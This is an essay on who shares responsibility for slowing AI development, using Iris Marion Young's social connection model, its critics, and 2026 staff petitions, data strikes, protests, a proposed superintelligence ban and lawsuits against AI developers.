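People who deserve no blame for the speed of AI may still have a duty to help change it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2006) defends such duties in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. Under her influential *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice has a responsibility to help put it right, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to what that person did.

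In an earlier version of the essay, Young (2005) illustrated the model with the campaign against sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its instructions to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner who breaks labour laws is to blame in the ordinary sense, which Young called the liability model. But many owners can say that competitors would undercut them if they paid more, and AI executives make a similar argument about their rivals. Shoppers abroad can say that they had nothing to do with it. Young thought that shoppers usually shouldn't be blamed but still had some responsibility.

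Unlike blame, responsibility under Young's social connection model is shared, so finding one person guilty does not release the others. Normal practice is also open to criticism under the model, whereas blame usually requires someone to have departed from it. That suits AI, whose speed seldom depends on anyone's misconduct. The responsibility is mainly for the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. One shopper's boycott would change nothing, and Young thought that for every sweatshop that closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

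Young also saw a practical advantage in not accusing people, who tend to respond by defending themselves or looking for someone else to blame. In a complicated industry they can always find someone. This is one reason to doubt that stigmatising AI staff would persuade many of them to support slowing down.

### How much each group should do

Young did not think that everyone has an equal share of the duty. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Council, she gave four measures to help people decide where to put their effort:

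- *Power* is the capacity to influence the process.
- *Privilege* is the advantage a person gets from it.
- *Interest* is how much a person stands to gain from changing it.
- *Collective ability* is membership of groups that can mobilise other people.

The table rates the five groups on these measures, assuming for now that AI is moving too fast. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence about each group.

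| Group | Power | Privilege | Interest in a slower pace | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Low alone, high together | High | Mixed | High |
| Data workers | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Executives | High | High | Low, unless rivals slow down too | High, within antitrust law |
| Public officials | High for legislators, low for clerks | Low | Depends on voters | High |
| Investors | High for a few partners, low for most | High | Low | Medium |

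Executives rank near the top on both duty and contribution, while officials rank much higher on duty than on contribution. Granting one permit adds little to the speed of AI because developers can often build elsewhere, but national legislators can slow every company in their country at once.

Although each data worker contributes almost nothing to the pace, data workers also rank higher, at least on interest, because many are training systems that could take over their own occupations. Young argued that victims of an injustice share the duty to fight it, partly because they know most about it. But garment workers often can't organise without outside support, and the same may be true of annotators. A researcher could help annotators simply by telling them which company they are working for.

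Past contributions matter less on these measures. A scientist who discovered an important method and then retired did far more to speed up AI than a senator elected in November 2026, but the senator can do more about the pace now. On Young's account, a senator who has had no part in AI development has no duty of this kind. That seems too narrow, because someone who comes across a drowning child ought to help even if they had no part in how the child fell in.

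### Is the process unjust?

The model applies only to injustice. Young says a structural injustice exists when social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundant resources. People who favour faster AI deny that its development fits this description. They could also use the model to argue that if delay keeps medicines from people who need them, everyone who helps to cause the delay shares a duty to end it. The four measures show who should act, but not whether they should slow AI down or speed it up.

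Some of the dangers also fit the definition better than others. Low pay for annotators is a familiar kind of injustice, but a risk of human extinction is harder to classify because it threatens the people who build AI as much as anyone else. One could reply that the builders chose the risk and receive most of the profit, while everyone else bears the risk without a say.

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, object that Young never explains what it means to "contribute" to an injustice. The definition determines who has the duty. If joining in a causal process is enough, someone who saves in an index fund may have a duty to change the pace of AI. If a contributor must be a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the injustice, as in the NESS test, the saver probably has no such duty.

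They also think Young gave up on liability too quickly. She assumed that people are liable for a harm only if it would have been smaller without them. Legal theorists widely reject that test, since it would excuse two people whose separate fires burn down the same house. On a broader view of causation, the companies that order clothes from sweatshops and the customers who buy them could be liable.

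Barry and Ferracioli's most troubling objection to Young's view is that it lets people put off acting, knowing that the delay will not add to their duty later. If duties depend only on the present and future, a developer that has raced for five years has no greater duty than an equally powerful one that held back. Young kept the liability model for ordinary wrongdoing, so she could blame people for ignoring their shared duty. But Barry and Ferracioli reply that this would bring her view much closer to the one she criticised.

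### Can everyone share a duty?

A duty shared by everyone may not lead anyone to act. In *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, Anne Schwenkenbecher calls the usual claim that such duties are collective "notoriously vague" and distinguishes two ways of acting together. In *distributive* action, such as neighbours taking turns to collect rubbish from a beach, each person's part is simple, and each only needs to believe that others will probably do theirs. *Cooperative* action, such as dancing a tango or lifting a heavy table, requires people to adjust to one another, and they usually need to know that the others know the plan.

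Large, unorganised groups can often manage distributive action, where each person contributes separately, but seldom cooperative action. Schwenkenbecher concludes that ordinary citizens can share a duty to act, but that this duty is collective only in a weak sense. Philosophers often argue from small rescues, such as two people working a winch to save someone from drowning, but these cases are misleading because the rescuers can see each other, the task is obvious and it happens once.

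Signing a petition for limits on AI, or voting for a candidate who promises them, is distributive action. A joint slowdown by rival developers is cooperative, because each has to know that the others are slowing down. The public can therefore be expected to sign and vote, but not to carry out a joint slowdown. Schwenkenbecher also discusses Felix Pinkert's view that people who can't yet act together may still have a joint duty if an obvious first step would enable them to. For AI developers, that step might be agreeing on how to check one another's training.

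### Staff petitions and organising

Researchers have already acted together several times. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a military contract after thousands of its employees objected. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. That showed how much power staff have, though they used it to restore their chief executive rather than to change the pace of development.

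Older campaigns were slower. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) cites accounts of the union that Google employees formed in 2021 to seek better conditions, and of workers at the camera company Polaroid who opposed apartheid. The Polaroid campaign began in 1970, and the company ended its sales in South Africa seven years later, which would be a long time in AI development.

The largest effort directly about speed is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition by staff at frontier developers. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, notes that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. People who doubt that AI is moving too fast could therefore sign it,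 and it partly avoids the dispute about whether the current pace is unjust.

Many signatories were senior figures, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Some of the people with the most power over the pace were therefore asking the government to help them use it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Cooperation requires that kind of knowledge. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

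Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI responded to the petition by agreeing that pacing might be necessary and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", while Meta declined to comment. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, responded by proposing to set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms.

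On 29 September several large technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January. The petition may have helped bring about these commitments, but so may the attack on Hugging Face that July. They concern how companies check their models and set no limit on how quickly the models improve.

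#### A seat on the board

*Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, proposes giving AI staff formal power. Employees could elect a member of the company's board or form a works council, which executives have to consult. German law already gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff. *Researchers United* argues that developers can't easily replace people who can extend what models do, some of whom earned $5 million or more a year, and that they worry less than executives about the share price.

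The essay also accepts that a single employee probably cannot stop a release, since executives control the budgets, and that others will replace employees who resign. It argues that sharing power with staff can make companies build faster, so employees with a board seat would have a say over the pace but might use it to speed up development.

### Data strikes and data workers' groups

In a data strike, people withhold the material that models learn from. Banerjee and colleagues' experiment on summaries suggests that a strike would have to be large to have much effect. The model's win rate would have been only 1 point lower if a sixth of the contributors had refused. It would have been 11 points lower if half had refused, almost the same as with no human examples.

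That calculation probably overstates how much a strike could hurt a company. Strikers can't take back examples a developer already has, and the developer can replace some of the ones they withhold with cheap synthetic data. Strikers would have more power where substitutes are poor, perhaps among the experts who design difficult tasks.

Organising such a strike would also be hard. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists scattered platform work, limited technical expertise and employers' greater knowledge as obstacles to collective action. In Nairobi, more than 150 people who had moderated content for companies including Facebook and OpenAI's contractors voted in 2023 to form a union, but their main concerns were pay and mental health. Hollywood writers, who already had a union, went on strike that year and won limits on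 how studios use AI, but their agreement left open whether studios may train models on the writers' work.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people who produce information bargain through organisations that the law supports. It argues that developers would also gain, because they would know more about where their data came from and could better predict harm. A developer might slow down during negotiations, but the proposal is meant to divide power more fairly and improve AI, not to slow development.

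### Shareholder proposals and protests

Shareholders can also act together, but most of their resolutions at American companies are only advisory. In 2024 a proposal from the union federation AFL-CIO that Apple report on its use of AI won about 37 per cent of the vote, but it did not address the speed of development. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold enough votes to defeat any such resolution.

Protesters have had little visible effect on the pace so far, and some have other aims. On 9 November 2026 activists who feared that the AI boom would end in an economic crash gathered at Anthropic's Manhattan offices to oppose its stock-market listing. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new AI models* reports that five were arrested after blocking an employee entrance. The listing went ahead ten days later.

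### Attempts to impose the duty by law

When a duty binds no one in particular, a law can solve the problem by naming who must obey. Young noted that governments justify labour standards in this way, because decent employers then need not fear that less scrupulous ones will undercut them. The table lists the main American attempts to do something similar for AI.

| Attempt | Whom it would bind | What it would require | Status |
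|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Any person or entity | No superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced development until a regulator has set rules | Not law |
| Florida's motion, September 2026 | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight | Pending in mid-November |
| Suits by eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values | Filed |
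| Suit by four nonprofits, 12 November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | No development or release of new models | Filed |

#### The bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar summarise their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It goes further than Sanders's U.S. Senate bill of March 2026 to halt data centre construction. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. A researcher could therefore go to prison under the bill, whereas the lawsuits are only against companies.

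The ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some existing models arguably meet that definition, and developers would want to know whether theirs do, since violating the ban could mean prison.

Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that support for the bill was unclear when its sponsors announced it. The November elections then gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone voted. Even with every Democrat in favour, the sponsors would be about 31 votes short in the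 House and 11 in the Senate.

#### The lawsuits

The nonprofits that sued in November are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work, and they cite the executives' own warnings. The nonprofits are thus using the executives' public statements about risk, like their calls to slow down, as evidence against their companies.

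Florida's case may already have had some effect. OpenAI spoke of its training pause after the state asked a judge to restrict the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The timing does not prove that the motion caused the pause, since OpenAI had its own safety reasons.

An order in the nonprofits' case would bind five companies, leaving smaller American developers and Chinese ones free to continue. The further behind those rivals were, the more the order would slow AI. The bill would cover every developer in the United States and direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere.
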